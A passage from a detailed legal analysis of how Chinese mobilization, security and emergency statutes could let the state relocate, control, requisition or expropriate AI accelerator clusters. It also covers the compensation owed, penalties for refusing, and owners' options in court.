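The clause's wording also fits this purpose poorly, though that is a smaller problem than the lack of any attack. 疏散 means to disperse, and putting 100,000 accelerators into one building concentrates them and gives an enemy a better target. A site that inspectors visit is also hard to call concealed. However, people do use 疏散 for moving a crowd to a single shelter, so the word doesn't rule out a common destination.

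When the authorities lift the mobilization measures under Article 19, they lose the legal basis for keeping evacuated equipment away from its owner's site. Article 55 doesn't require anyone to bring the equipment back, though, so the company might have to arrange that itself.

### Special measures

The chapter on special measures gives the central authorities wider control. It covers Articles 71 to 75 of the April draft, which are probably Articles 73 to 77 of the enacted law. Kwiatkowski, in *China’s New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, cites the article on wartime information as number 72, and in the draft it was number 70. The draft allows these measures in the area under mobilization:

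- control of industries, including telecommunications, information networks, energy, transport and commerce
- necessary limits on people's activities and on the areas that goods and vehicles may enter or leave
- special working arrangements in companies and public bodies
- priority transport for the armed forces
- other special measures, as needed

The State Council and the Central Military Commission make the decision, whether it covers the whole country or a single city. If it covers only part of a province, the provincial government and provincial military command carry it out. A city would therefore need a decision from Beijing to restrict its data centers, although it could order an evacuation within its boundaries on its own authority.

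The authorities can use control of an industry to stop accelerators from running without seizing them. They could order cloud companies to close outside connections or suspend large training runs. They could also tell the grid company to limit the electricity supply. The 10,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier example needs about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, so a limit of 1 megawatt would force most of it to shut down. The draft's list of industries is open-ended, so it could cover a developer that trains models on its own machines, even if the developer denies that it belongs to the telecom or information-network industry. Limiting the electricity would work whether or not the list covers the developer.

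Hoffman notes that the draft added radio to the industries under wartime control, and thinks this could in practice include requisitioning civilian satellite systems. A control order could certainly give military traffic priority on a satellite network. But requisition has its own chapter and conditions, and officials should not be able to avoid them by calling a taking "control".

The limits on goods come closer to relocation, but they only bar movement into or out of an area. An order could forbid companies to take accelerators out of Fujian or into a border county. On this wording, it could not require a company to send them to a named building. Kwiatkowski warns foreign companies that they could lose the chance to move staff, data and capital out of China as soon as the state orders mobilization. The limits on goods would be one of the clauses that prevented them from moving hardware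 out.

The authorities might achieve relocation by combining the two kinds of control. For example, they could ban clusters of more than 1,000 accelerators from operating in Fujian except at three approved sites. A company with such a cluster elsewhere in the province would not be ordered to move it, but would earn nothing from it until it did. This is probably the most workable route to relocation in the chapter. In a partial mobilization, the company could instead move the cluster to a province outside the mobilized area, so the authorities would also have to stop accelerators from leaving that area.

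It is safer to read the open-ended final item as covering controls similar to those already on the list than as authorizing direct relocation orders. The draft allows special measures only "in accordance with law", and legislators put requisition, expropriation and evacuation in separate articles with separate conditions. Those conditions would mean very little if the final item covered all three. The item might still support a relocation order, because its only stated limit is need and moving a cluster is arguably milder than shutting down an industry.

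Much would depend on whether the company could still use its machines. If its staff could log in remotely and keep serving customers, the order would have changed little besides the machines' location. If the accelerators were locked in a warehouse, the company would have lost the use of them, which is most of what an owner loses in a requisition, and officials would struggle to explain why they had not followed the requisition rules. But requisition is also a poor fit for storage, so an order to lock the chips away does not fit neatly under either power.

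Huang Haihua, spokesperson for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, told reporters on 21 August 2026 that the second draft added requirements that special measures be necessary and reasonable, and that the authorities adjust them promptly as circumstances change. The enacted law seems to have kept these requirements. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells intelligence on Chinese firms, lists "necessity, reasonableness, and timeliness" among the additions.

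A necessity test would make it harder to justify moving equipment when a milder order would do. If closing a cluster's outside connections kept an intruder out, officials would struggle to show that they needed to truck 1,250 servers across the province. The April draft also limits special measures to a set area and period, and requires the authorities to end them promptly once they are unnecessary. The requisition articles set no such time limit. The authorities could presumably extend a special measure, but an order to keep accelerators at a site indefinitely would look irregular from the start.

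The Article 14 shortcut probably fits special measures better than requisition, because the decision to impose special measures already belongs to the State Council and the Central Military Commission. The draft's article on military exercises and training also allows temporary controls. The army might use it to have a data center close its outside connections for a weekend exercise, but it would be a poor basis for moving the cluster.

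### Calling up people and trucks

Even a lawful relocation order needs people to carry it out. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so 1,250 of them weigh more than 160 tonnes, excluding packaging. The new site also needs power, cooling and fast network connections before the machines are useful.

The duty of defense service could supply most of the labor. According to Datenna, Article 60 of the enacted law applies this duty to companies in sectors including transport, telecommunications, cybersecurity, construction and energy. A logistics firm could provide drivers, and a telecom carrier could connect the new site. Governments at county level or above organize the service. Under the April draft, local governments direct the teams that deal with war damage or public order, while the military directs those that support its operations.

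The draft's articles on defense service cover who serves, who commands them and who provides for them. They do not transfer a company's property to the state, so Datenna goes too far in concluding that any Chinese company in these sectors is legally "a defence asset" once the state mobilizes. A telecom carrier on defense service might well have to move its own servers, for example to restore connections after an air raid. But moving chips so that officials can monitor them for years is not obviously military support, relief from war damage or help with public order.

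The logistics firm could supply the trucks and their drivers as part of its service, or the authorities could obtain the trucks under separate rules on civilian transport, such as Shaanxi's. The national rules may soon change, because the transport ministry's 2026 legislative plan lists a revision of the National Defense Transportation Law among its most advanced projects. Article 43 of the Mobilization Law also requires companies that have agreed to store or deliver strategic goods to put mobilization needs first once the state mobilizes.

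These powers cover a truck but not its cargo, so a logistics firm with a valid transport order would still need separate authorization, such as the owner's consent, an evacuation decision or a requisition order, before loading another company's servers.

The state has more influence over a data center's location before it is built. Articles 27 and 28 of the Mobilization Law require certain construction projects to meet defense requirements, and officials must consult the military when planning and approving them. The state planning agency and the Central Military Commission's departments draw up the list of these projects with other ministries. It is unclear whether data centers are on the list. If they are, the military could object to a coastal site in peacetime, though the duty to consult does not give it a veto. These articles give no power to move a cluster that is already running.

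### The National Security Law of 2015

Officials could also cite the National Security Law, which covers a very broad range of subjects but grants few specific powers. Article 77 requires citizens and organizations to assist national security work and to give the security agencies, the police and the military "necessary" support. Article 79 requires companies to cooperate with security measures taken by government departments. Neither article requires a mobilization or an emergency, so the government could cite both in peacetime.

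Suppose the Ministry of State Security tells a developer that foreign hackers could reach its cluster and asks it to move the machines to a safer building. The developer would very likely agree, but that doesn't mean the law obliges it to. Article 79 creates a duty to cooperate with a measure and assumes that the department already has the authority to take it. Article 77 is even vaguer. If "assistance" included surrendering or relocating any property an agency asked for, the detailed conditions in the other statutes would be largely unnecessary.

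Once the state declares an emergency or a state of war, or decides to mobilize, Article 65 of the law allows the responsible authorities to take special measures that restrict people's rights or add to their duties. These measures must follow statute or rules made by the Standing Committee. Article 66 adds much the same proportionality test as the Emergency Response Law. Under Article 81, people and organizations that lose property by supporting national security work receive compensation under other state rules.

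Article 65 may create a power to take property, or it may only refer to powers in other statutes. A government lawyer could use the law's history to argue that it creates a separate power. In December 2014 Li Shishi, then head of the Legislative Affairs Commission, told the Standing Committee that existing security legislation fell far short of the country's needs. Li described the new law as comprehensive, overarching and foundational. The lawyer might say that a law with that purpose must have added some power for use in a crisis.

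It is better read as only referring to other powers. A foundational law can add principles and duties without adding a power to seize equipment, and "in accordance with" means that the measures themselves are set out elsewhere. The contents page in the industry ministry's 2022 handbook of security statutes lists seven chapters, none of them on taking property.

By contrast, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which the same handbook reprints, explicitly grants a power to requisition. Its Article 17 lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, and requires them to return what they take.

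Article 65 leaves one opening, because it accepts Standing Committee rules as well as statutes. After mobilizing, the Standing Committee could adopt a short decision requiring every cluster above a certain size to move to a listed site. That decision would be the source of the power, and its wording would settle most of the questions that the existing clauses leave open.

### The instruments compared

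China could also impose martial law during turmoil or rioting so grave that only extraordinary measures can keep order, under the *Martial Law of the People's Republic of China (Chinese Text)* (1996, copy from CECC, a US congressional commission). The Standing Committee decides for the country or a whole province, and the State Council decides for part of a province. An AI accident without unrest would not qualify.

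New rules may change some of these answers. China Daily reported in August that officials planned supporting regulations for the revised Mobilization Law, and Zhang wrote in November that government departments still had to complete detailed rules. The table gives the most likely reading for now and includes requisition and expropriation for comparison.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | Effect on ownership | Power to fix a location |
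|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation and concealment (Mobilization Law, Article 55) | Mobilization | The area's government, or the next one up if the move crosses a boundary | None | Yes, to protect equipment from war damage |
| Control of industries (special measures) | Mobilization | State Council and Central Military Commission | None, but can stop use | Indirect, by banning operation elsewhere |
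| Limits on movement of goods (special measures) | Mobilization | State Council and Central Military Commission | None | Can close areas, but not choose a destination |
| "Other special measures" | Mobilization | State Council and Central Military Commission | None | Arguable |
| Defense service | Mobilization | Governments at county level or above | None | No, it supplies labor |
| Civilian transport rules (Shaanxi's measures) | War, military exercises, or disaster relief involving troops | Governments at county level or above | None for the cargo | No, they supply vehicles and crews |
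| National Security Law, Articles 77 and 79 | None needed | The agency asking for help | None | No |
| National Security Law, Article 65 | Mobilization, war or a state of emergency | Authorities acting under another statute or Standing Committee rules | Depends on those rules | Depends on those rules |
| Control of equipment in an accident (Emergency Response Law, Article 73) | An accident | Government leading the response | None, but can stop use | No |
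| Martial Law | Grave unrest | Standing Committee or State Council | Temporary use by the state | Only while the state is using the equipment |
| Requisition (Mobilization Law, Chapter 10) | Mobilization and a shortage of reserves | Governments at county level or above | Owner keeps title, state has use | Yes, while the state is using the equipment |
| Expropriation (Mobilization Law, Chapter 10) | Mobilization and a shortage of reserves | Probably governments at county level or above | Title passes to the state | Yes, as owner |

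## Compensation owed to the owner

The state has to pay when it requisitions or expropriates accelerators, but no public national rule seems to set out how to value them. For a large cluster, the compensation owed could differ by hundreds of millions of yuan a year between plausible readings of the same statutes. Owners are in a weaker position if officials only order them to move or switch off their machines, because the known provisions for those orders contain no payment terms.

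### What the statutes promise

| Statute | Standard | What the state pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Articles 117 and 245 | Fair and reasonable | The requisition, and any later damage or loss |
| Emergency Response Law, Article 12 | Fair and reasonable | The requisition, and any later damage or loss |
| National Defense Law, Article 51 | Fair and reasonable | Direct economic losses from expropriation or requisition |
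| Mobilization Law, Chapter 10 (wording of the April 2026 draft, Article 65) | Fair and reasonable | Property that is lost or beyond repair, and direct economic losses from requisition |

Article 51, in China Daily's translation, uses both "fair and reasonable" and "direct economic losses." The first phrase concerns how much the state pays and the second limits which losses count, so they are compatible.

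The more important difference is that the Civil Code and the Emergency Response Law require compensation for any requisition, while the defense statutes require the owner to show a direct economic loss. Under the civil statutes, a city that requisitions 1,000 accelerators for 30 days and returns them in perfect order owes the company something for their use. In a mobilization, officials might say that the company suffered no direct economic loss because it got all its servers back in working order.

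Article 65 of the April draft (NPC Observer, *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision*, 2026) lists direct economic losses separately from property that is lost or beyond repair, so the term must cover something besides destruction. Repair bills are the obvious candidate, but the term could also cover what a company keeps paying for machines it cannot use.

The enacted successor to Article 65 seems close to the draft. According to 紫牛新闻, officials in Nanjing told local managers that the state gives fair and reasonable compensation for destroyed or lost goods and for direct economic losses. The officials were describing requisition, and the news report includes no rule for valuing expropriated property.

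Kwiatkowski considers the revised wording an improvement, because the 2010 law promised only compensation under state regulations. The improvement is small, because the National Defense Law had already promised fair and reasonable compensation for the same takings since January 2021.

Kwiatkowski also noticed that the revision dropped a sentence requiring the state to pay for converting requisitioned property to military use. The April draft already lacked that sentence, but it has a more general one that leaves the funding of requisition and compensation to state rules, so the drafters may have merged the two. If a government did charge the owner for a conversion, the owner could claim the cost back as a direct loss.

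### Which losses are direct

Neither defense statute defines direct economic loss. The closest definition is probably in rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2022 on damages for *unlawful* official acts. Under those rules, direct losses include interest and the income a commercial vehicle would have earned while it was off the road. If officials wrongly close a business, it can recover necessary running costs, including equipment rent and depreciation, and the wages of staff who must stay on.

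The rules do not govern lawful requisitions, but a court might well start with them if it had to define "direct". Nothing requires a judge to extend the clause on vehicles to computers, but doing so would help a cloud company, because a rented server earns money by the hour, much as a taxi does, and past invoices show how much.

| Loss | Requisition during mobilization | Requisition in a civil emergency |
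|---|---|---|
| Destroyed or missing accelerators | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs and unusual wear | Yes | Yes |
| Dismantling, transport and reinstallation | Yes, if the owner pays for them | Yes, if the owner pays for them |
| Depreciation while the state has the machines | Probably | Probably |
| Ordinary rental income | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Customers who leave for good | Probably not | Probably not |
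| Profits from planned expansion | No | Probably not |
| Delayed research | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

Chinese law does sometimes require compensation for lost business. Under the State Council's 2011 regulation on expropriating buildings on state-owned urban land, the owner of a data center would receive at least the market price of similar property, plus compensation for suspended business based partly on the building's earnings before the expropriation. So if the state took both the building and the servers, the company might be paid for interrupted business only because it had lost the building. An owner could argue that fairness requires the same compensation when the state takes servers. The better reading is less favorable to the owner, because the regulation expressly lists business losses and Chapter 10 does not.

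Owners would have difficulty claiming compensation for lost customers, even when the loss is real. The hospital group in the earlier example might move to another provider during the six-month requisition and never come back. The cloud company could show the canceled contract, but officials would say the hospital group chose to leave. Contract penalties should be a smaller problem, because a government order will often count as force majeure (an event that excuses a party from performing a contract).

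For an AI developer, the delay may cost more than the hardware. If the army takes the cluster halfway through a four-month training run, a competitor may release its model first, and the developer has no realistic claim for the resulting loss. It would have a better claim for work that the order destroyed. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so they can resume training later. If officials cut the power before the developer can save a new copy, the electricity and machine time spent since the last one would be a fairly direct loss.

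### How one province calculates and pays

No national rule sets compensation amounts, so local authorities decide the details. Shaanxi's 2007 measures on civilian transport are one example of a local scheme.

Under Shaanxi's measures, owners can claim for the loss, damage or depreciation of vehicles, related equipment and facilities such as ports and stations. They can also claim for the wages or allowances of the people who operate and support these assets, and for other direct property losses that deserve reasonable compensation. The measures don't mention lost profit.

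Depreciation is the most useful item for an owner of accelerators. Shaanxi's transport rule compensates owners for the value a truck loses during a requisition, even if it comes back undamaged. This is good evidence that "direct" losses can include ordinary loss of value over time, although the provincial rule does not bind anyone valuing servers.

The measures set no daily rate for a truck. For mobilization and exercises they refer to national rules, and for disaster relief involving troops they tell the provincial defense transport authority and the finance department to write a separate standard. The procedure is more precise:

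1. The military unit or other user returns the vehicle and certifies how it was used and what damage it suffered.
2. The owner takes the certificate to the defense transport authority where the vehicle is registered and applies for compensation.
3. The authority checks the claim and sends it to the government at its own level for approval.
4. The authority pays within one month of approval.

The one-month deadline gives the owner limited protection because the government has no deadline for approving the claim. The user also writes the certificate on which the claim depends. Damage to an accelerator that ran too hot for months may only appear later, unlike a dent in a truck, so a cloud company would want its own temperature and error logs as well as the certificate.

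Article 51 of the National Defense Law makes governments at or above the county level responsible for compensation, even when the army is the user. Governments in Shaanxi must put the cost of transport mobilization in their own budgets. The revised Mobilization Law divides mobilization spending between central and local budgets according to their respective responsibilities (Article 9, in the text published by People's Daily), but does not specify the shares. Local funding could become a serious problem in a place like Guizhou, which hosts large data centers for customers elsewhere. One year's compensation for a big cluster could exceed a poor county's annual revenue, which would give the county a strong incentive to choose the lowest valuation.

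Article 78 of the April draft provides for disciplining officials who fail to pay compensation as the rules require. That gives them some reason to pay, but only once someone has determined what the rules require. Neither the draft nor Article 51 sets a payment deadline or provides for interest.

### Orders to move or shut down

Compensation is least certain for the orders that are easiest to issue. Article 55 of the Mobilization Law lets governments evacuate goods but does not specify who pays for transport or downtime. The April draft's articles on special measures do not mention compensation either. If the authorities cut most of a cluster's power for a year, the company would lose most of its income while still paying its rent and loans.

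An owner would have to look for a more general rule. Article 58 of the National Defense Law allows compensation for direct economic losses from defense development or military operations, but only under "relevant State regulations". In China Daily's translation, organizations "may be compensated", which is weaker than the duty in Article 51. Article 12 of the revised Mobilization Law protects the lawful rights of organizations that take part in mobilization, but does not entitle them to a particular payment. Xu Kui told Tong that the protected rights include those that arise from taking part and those in the Constitution and other laws.

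Article 49 provides compensation for a company's direct economic losses from a military production or repair task. This provision does not clearly cover a developer that has to serve a drone maker before its other customers, because the developer has no such task itself. The developer would presumably have to rely on the price in its contract with the drone maker.

The defense-service chapter of the April draft does not reimburse a company for the wages it keeps paying to staff who are called up. Shaanxi, by contrast, counts the wages of drivers and support crews as a compensable loss. A cloud company that lends the army 30 engineers along with its servers would therefore do better to claim their wages as part of the requisition, since it could at least cite Shaanxi's example.

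A government short of money therefore has a reason to prefer control orders to requisition. But an owner that lost all use of its machines under a control order could argue that the order amounted to a requisition and claim compensation.

### Private companies and foreign investors

Article 61 of the Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, requires authorities to keep strictly to their legal powers, conditions and procedures when they expropriate or requisition property, and to give fair and reasonable compensation. The article sets no method for valuing the property, so a private cloud company gains little from it in a dispute over price. The law also forbids officials to demand contributions of money or goods from private companies. That would help a company that a city had pressed to "donate" accelerator time without issuing a requisition order.

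The law covers businesses that Chinese citizens control. Foreign investors have stronger protection on paper. Article 20 of the Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, allows the state to expropriate foreign investments only in special circumstances and in the public interest. When the state expropriates or requisitions them, it must follow the legal procedure and promptly give fair and reasonable compensation.

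Article 21 of the implementing regulations goes further for expropriation, requiring the state not to discriminate and to pay the investment's market value. It does not mention requisition. A foreign investor is therefore owed market value if the state keeps its servers, but only the general standard applies if the state borrows them for, say, three years. These rules affect how much the state pays, not whether it can take the equipment.

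It is less clear whose equipment qualifies, because the rules protect the "investment" of a foreign investor, but the servers usually belong to a subsidiary in China. Taking the whole business would plainly affect the investment. If officials took only 200 accelerators from a car factory, they might argue that the investor still had its factory. That argument seems weak, because it would let a state take a subsidiary's assets piece by piece without ever paying market value.

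Some of the largest Chinese technology groups could also try to use these rules. The listed parents of Alibaba and Tencent are Cayman Islands companies that own some of their mainland subsidiaries directly, so those subsidiaries formally have a foreign investor. Under the Private Economy Promotion Law, private companies with foreign investment are also subject to the foreign investment rules. It is unclear whether the Chinese government would accept a claim for market value on this basis from a group it regards as Chinese.

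Foreign investors may also generally transfer compensation out of China in yuan or foreign currency. This right could be less useful during mobilization, because the April draft lists finance first among the industries that the authorities may control.

China has investment treaties with many countries, and their terms vary. Under the 2003 treaty with Germany, compensation for expropriation equals the investment's value immediately before the expropriation happened or became public, whichever came first. China must pay without delay and with interest. The treaty also covers measures that have the same effect as expropriation, so a German parent company could argue that a requisition lasting most of a chip's useful life qualifies.

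For losses due to war or a national emergency, the same treaty requires only that China treat German investors at least as well as its own investors and those of other countries. If Chinese cloud companies received only depreciation for requisitioned servers, a German company could not use this clause to demand full rent.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement that includes China, Japan, South Korea and the Southeast Asian states, also requires fair market value for expropriation. But investors cannot bring international claims under it themselves, and its security exception covers measures a state considers necessary in war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has no investment treaty with China, so an American parent company could normally rely only on Chinese law.

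### An illustrative valuation

The calculations below use assumed prices. A company owns 10,000 new accelerators in 1,250 servers. Each server costs 2 million yuan, so the cluster is worth 2.5 billion yuan. The state requisitions it for one year and returns it undamaged.

| Reading | Calculation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| No damage, so nothing owed | None | 0 |
| Straight-line depreciation over five years | 2.5 billion ÷ 5 | 500 million yuan |
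| Market rent at 10 yuan per accelerator-hour | 10,000 × 8,760 hours × 10 | 876 million yuan |
| For contrast, expropriation at market value on the first day | 1,250 × 2 million | 2.5 billion yuan |

Under the first reading, the company gets its machines back with a fifth of their working life gone and receives nothing for the loss. This seems unfair and conflicts with Shaanxi's treatment of trucks. It would also make a requisition cheaper for the state the longer it lasted, since five years of free use would use up the cluster's entire working life.

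Under the second reading, depreciation is a rough way to repay the owner for the state's year of use. An official could object that the chips would have lost value anyway, which is true, but the owner would normally have earned income from them in the meantime. The figure depends heavily on the assumed life of a server. It would be 625 million yuan for a four-year life and about 417 million for a six-year life.

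The third reading assumes that customers rent every accelerator for every hour of the year, which no provider manages. At 57 percent occupancy, the rent would roughly equal the depreciation. The rent also normally includes electricity. The cluster would draw 12.5 megawatts before cooling, or about 110 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost 55 million yuan at an assumed half a yuan per kilowatt-hour. If the army paid that bill, the company's claim should fall by the same amount.

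For a requisition under the Mobilization Law, the most likely result is the second reading plus documented expenses, such as wages and reinstallation. Rent is easier to defend in a civil emergency, because the civil statutes make the state pay for the requisition itself. The amounts are also more manageable. The city that borrows 1,000 accelerators for 30 days would owe 7.2 million yuan in full rent, or about 4.1 million for depreciation.

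Leasing complicates the claim but does not necessarily increase it. If a finance company owns 3,000 of the 10,000 accelerators, 150 million of the 500 million yuan in depreciation is on its machines. The cloud company may still have to make its lease payments, which normally cover that depreciation. The government should not pay both companies for the same loss, so the companies would need to agree on which of them claims it.

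In an expropriation, the owner's direct loss is roughly the value of what the state took. Only the foreign investment rules clearly specify "market value", and for a Chinese-owned company officials might prefer book value (the purchase price less depreciation). After two years, the cluster's book value would be 1.5 billion yuan. Its market price could be well below that if faster chips had appeared, or well above it if export controls had made replacements scarce. The valuation date also matters, because announcing that the state would take thousands of accelerators could change their price.

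The state could also pay less by requisitioning the new cluster before expropriating it. If it requisitioned the cluster for a year under the first reading and then expropriated it at a book value of 2 billion yuan, it would save 500 million yuan compared with expropriating it at the start. Paying depreciation for the year of use would remove the saving. If the state paid full market rent and rents held steady, the requisition would cost more than the original 2.5 billion yuan after about 34 months.

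## Refusal, penalties and challenge in court

A company that objects to an order, or to the price, can refuse to hand over its accelerators, or it can obey and sue. Refusal carries penalties and would probably only delay the handover. A lawsuit is much safer, but it is unlikely to bring the machines back in time, so it is mostly a way to get more money.

### What happens to a company that refuses

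The National Defense Law contains only a general rule, in Article 11, that organizations that refuse their defense obligations are legally liable (English text on Lexis China). The details are in the Mobilization Law's chapter on legal liability. That chapter covers Articles 76 to 79 in the April draft hosted by NPC Observer, and probably Articles 78 to 81 in the enacted law, because it has two more articles than the draft.

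Under the draft, if a company refuses or delays a requisition, a government first orders it to comply by a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the government compels it to comply and may also fine it. The draft sets no minimum or maximum fine, so it is hard to say how much a large cloud company could be fined.

The same steps apply to a company that obstructs the conversion of requisitioned servers, stops its engineers from doing defense service or gives false data to the potential survey. The survey also runs in peacetime, so a company could be fined for hiding 2,000 accelerators from it even when there is no mobilization. The draft does not list refusal to evacuate equipment or to obey a control order, but a final item on any other breach of the law would probably cover both.

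Individuals face the same order and compulsion as companies, but no fine. A researcher with 20 accelerators at home would therefore risk less than a company with the same hardware.

The Administrative Compulsion Law of 2011 normally requires officials to give a written reminder before using force, and it bars enforcement at night or on public holidays except in urgent cases. An army unit's immediate need for servers would usually count as urgent, and police could then open the data hall while technicians disconnected the machines.

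Force is less useful for getting passwords. If the company's administrators withheld them, the unit might have to wipe the servers and rebuild the cluster's software, which could take days or weeks. A government that only wanted to hold the chips in a guarded building wouldn't need the passwords.

A company that asks a regiment to make its request through the government is not refusing. Refusing because it thinks the reserves are sufficient is much riskier, since the company can't see what they contain.

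Managers and staff also face personal penalties. Under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, police can detain someone for up to ten days for obstructing an official. If the person uses violence or threats, Article 277 of the Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison.

Refusal carries less legal risk in a civil emergency. Under the Emergency Response Law, officials can order a company to correct its conduct, but administrative penalties follow only if the refusal has serious consequences. To penalize the company, the city that wanted 1,000 accelerators for 30 days would have to show, for example, that the refusal had kept the hospitals offline for longer.

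### The wartime offense

Under Article 381 of the Criminal Law, refusing military expropriation or requisition in wartime is punishable by up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious. The 1997 text covered only requisition. The Standing Committee added expropriation in 2009, seventeen years before the same change to the Mobilization Law.

*Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources in Case of War* (Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, 2026) lists criminal penalties among the consequences of refusing to provide resources. This is broadly correct, but the Mobilization Law relies on the Criminal Law to define the crime, and that offense depends on whether it is wartime, not on whether there is a mobilization.

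Under Article 451 of the Criminal Law, wartime begins when the state declares a state of war, when troops receive a combat mission or when an enemy attacks by surprise. Time that troops spend enforcing martial law or dealing with sudden violent incidents also counts. However, the definition applies expressly to "this chapter", which covers crimes by military personnel, and Article 381 is in a different chapter. Prosecutors would very likely use the definition because the Code has no other, but a defense lawyer could point out that it was written for soldiers.

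On this definition, the country can be mobilized without being at war. Suppose the Standing Committee mobilizes several provinces because a runaway model is disrupting payment systems, and no troops have a combat mission. A company that refused a requisition could be forced to comply and fined, but Article 381 should not apply. The earlier example of the 10,000-accelerator cluster is less clear, because the cyber-defense unit is responding to sustained attacks on military networks and its orders may well amount to a combat mission. The company might have no way of knowing, because such orders are usually secret.

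Prosecution guidelines from 2008 explain what makes a refusal serious:

- refusing three or more times without good reason
- using violence, threats or deception
- organizing or inciting others to refuse
- refusing an important requisition and so affecting an important military task

Under the last item, a single polite refusal could be enough. Hiding servers in a warehouse would probably count as deception, and a joint letter from five cloud companies declining to cooperate might count as organizing others.

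Article 381 provides no punishment for the company itself. Under a 2014 interpretation by the Standing Committee, prosecutors can instead charge the people who planned, organized or carried out the act, so the risk falls on executives. The article also covers only military takings. It would not obviously apply to a city that requisitioned servers for its ambulance system, or to an evacuation order that let the company keep its machines. There seem to be no public prosecutions under the article, and China has not fought a war since the article took effect.

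### Which decisions a court will hear

Article 12 of the Administrative Litigation Law, the statute on suing government bodies, lets owners challenge decisions on expropriation, requisition and compensation in court. Owners normally have six months to sue after learning of the decision. If the defendant is a government at county level or above, the case starts in an intermediate court, one level above the local court.

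Article 13 excludes "acts of state such as defense and foreign affairs". In a 2018 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court defined these as acts on defense and foreign affairs that bodies such as the State Council, the Central Military Commission and the defense and foreign ministries carry out in the name of the state, with authority from the Constitution and statute. The definition also covers declarations of a state of emergency and similar acts by bodies with the power to make them.

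The court's earlier definition, from 2000, also named martial law and general mobilization. The judges probably didn't drop those words to start reviewing mobilization, because the new list is open-ended and mobilization is plainly a defense matter. The statute also allows suits only against administrative bodies, and the Standing Committee is a legislature.

An order from a county to a named company is different because the county acts in its own name, and Article 12 mentions requisition without making an exception for defense. A government lawyer could reply that the county is only carrying out an act of state. Article 15 of the revised Mobilization Law, in 人民日报's text, gives that reply some support because it has local governments implement mobilization according to tasks from above. But if the task were to find 10,000 accelerators, the county would still have chosen the company, the quantity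 it must supply and the dates. A court could review those choices without reviewing the decision to mobilize.

Whether an owner can sue therefore depends heavily on the form of the order. If the State Council ordered a requisition across a dozen provinces, owners would have trouble finding a court to hear them, because the rules on jurisdiction cover suits against its ministries and local governments but not against the State Council itself. Article 13 also bars suits against orders of general application. A provincial decree that every cluster above 1,000 accelerators must move to a listed site would probably count as one, and an owner would have to wait to sue until officials applied the decree to its own cluster.

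| Decision | Would a court hear a challenge? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilization | No | Act of state, and the Standing Committee is not an administrative body |
| Measures under the Article 14 shortcut | Almost certainly not | Defense acts by the State Council and the Central Military Commission |
| Requisition order from the State Council itself | Probably not | Possible act of state, and no court with clear jurisdiction |
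| General decree covering all large clusters | Not directly | Order of general application |
| Evacuation order to one company | Probably | Local government imposes a duty on a named company |
| Requisition or expropriation order to one company from a county or province | Probably | Article 12 names these decisions |
| Compensation decision, or a fine for refusal | Yes | Article 12 names both |
| A PLA unit's treatment of the machines | Very unlikely | The army is not an administrative body |

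The last row is another reason for a company to insist on a government order, because it may have nobody to sue if it hands its servers to a military unit after only a phone call.

### What the owner can win, and when

Once a court accepts the case, the government must prove that its decision was lawful. However, the evidence of a shortage of reserves would probably be a state secret, and a judge in a provincial capital would very likely accept a short statement from higher authorities instead.

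The owner has to prove its loss, unless the government's own conduct made that impossible. If officials took 1,250 servers without giving a receipt, and 40 accelerators later turned out to be missing, the company could argue that the government should bear the burden of proof. The company's own inventory and photographs would still be useful evidence.

A court can annul an unlawful requisition decision. But if annulment would seriously harm the national or public interest, the court must leave the decision in force and only declare it unlawful, usually with an order to remedy the harm to the owner. A government at war could easily argue that this exception applies because the army still needs the cluster. The owner's best prospect is to dispute the compensation, because the court can change the amount itself if officials calculated it wrongly.

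A lawsuit does not normally suspend the order. The court can suspend it if the damage would be irreparable and a pause would not harm the national or public interest, but few judges would find both conditions met during mobilization.

The owner can also ask for administrative reconsideration, which is a review by a government rather than a court. The owner has 60 days to apply, at no charge, and the decision is due within 60 days, or 90 in complicated cases. The reviewing government can consider whether an order was sensible as well as lawful. For example, it could cut a requisition from 4,000 accelerators to the 1,000 a city needed. The Administrative Reconsideration Law also excludes acts of state in defense and foreign affairs.

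The government above a county reviews the county's decision, and it may be the same government that told the county to find the accelerators. A province reviews its own decisions. An owner that loses a province's review can sue or ask the State Council for a ruling, which is final.

The owner's main problem is how long a challenge takes. Reconsideration could take 90 days. The owner then has 15 days to sue, the first court normally has six months to decide, and an appeal adds another three months or so. The whole process could last about thirteen months, and a six-month requisition would end long before that. If the state had instead expropriated the 2.5-billion-yuan cluster valued earlier, the machines would have lost more than a fifth of their value by the end of the process.

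### When mobilization interrupts the case

Article 75 of the April draft, probably Article 77 now, covers lawsuits, reconsideration, arbitration and state compensation claims that cannot proceed normally because of a mobilization order. The usual rules on suspending deadlines and proceedings apply to them unless another statute provides otherwise.

The suspension is not automatic. If air raids closed the courts in Fuzhou, a company there would not lose its claim by missing the six-month deadline, but a company in Guiyang, where the courts were still open, probably would. The article also requires a mobilization order, so it would not apply while the State Council and the Central Military Commission were using the Article 14 shortcut. The Administrative Litigation Law has a separate rule for time lost to force majeure, but filing early would be safer.

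A suspension protects the claim but does not speed it up, so if the proceedings stopped for two years, the army could keep using the cluster during that time.

The article gives owners a useful argument that not everything officials do after a mobilization order is an act of state, because legislators assumed that reconsideration and claims against the state would continue during mobilization wherever possible.

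### Penalties for officials

Officials who refuse to register requisitioned accelerators or give a receipt face discipline under Article 78 of the April draft, which also covers misuse, failure to return property and unpaid compensation. Discipline for public officials ranges from a warning to dismissal.

However, the same article punishes officials who refuse a mobilization order from above or delay carrying out a plan. An official in Guizhou might be told to have 5,000 accelerators on trucks by Friday while the owner is asking for an inventory by serial number. Superiors would notice a missed deadline at once, but nobody might notice a vague receipt until the machines were returned. Most officials would probably take the accelerators and finish the list later.

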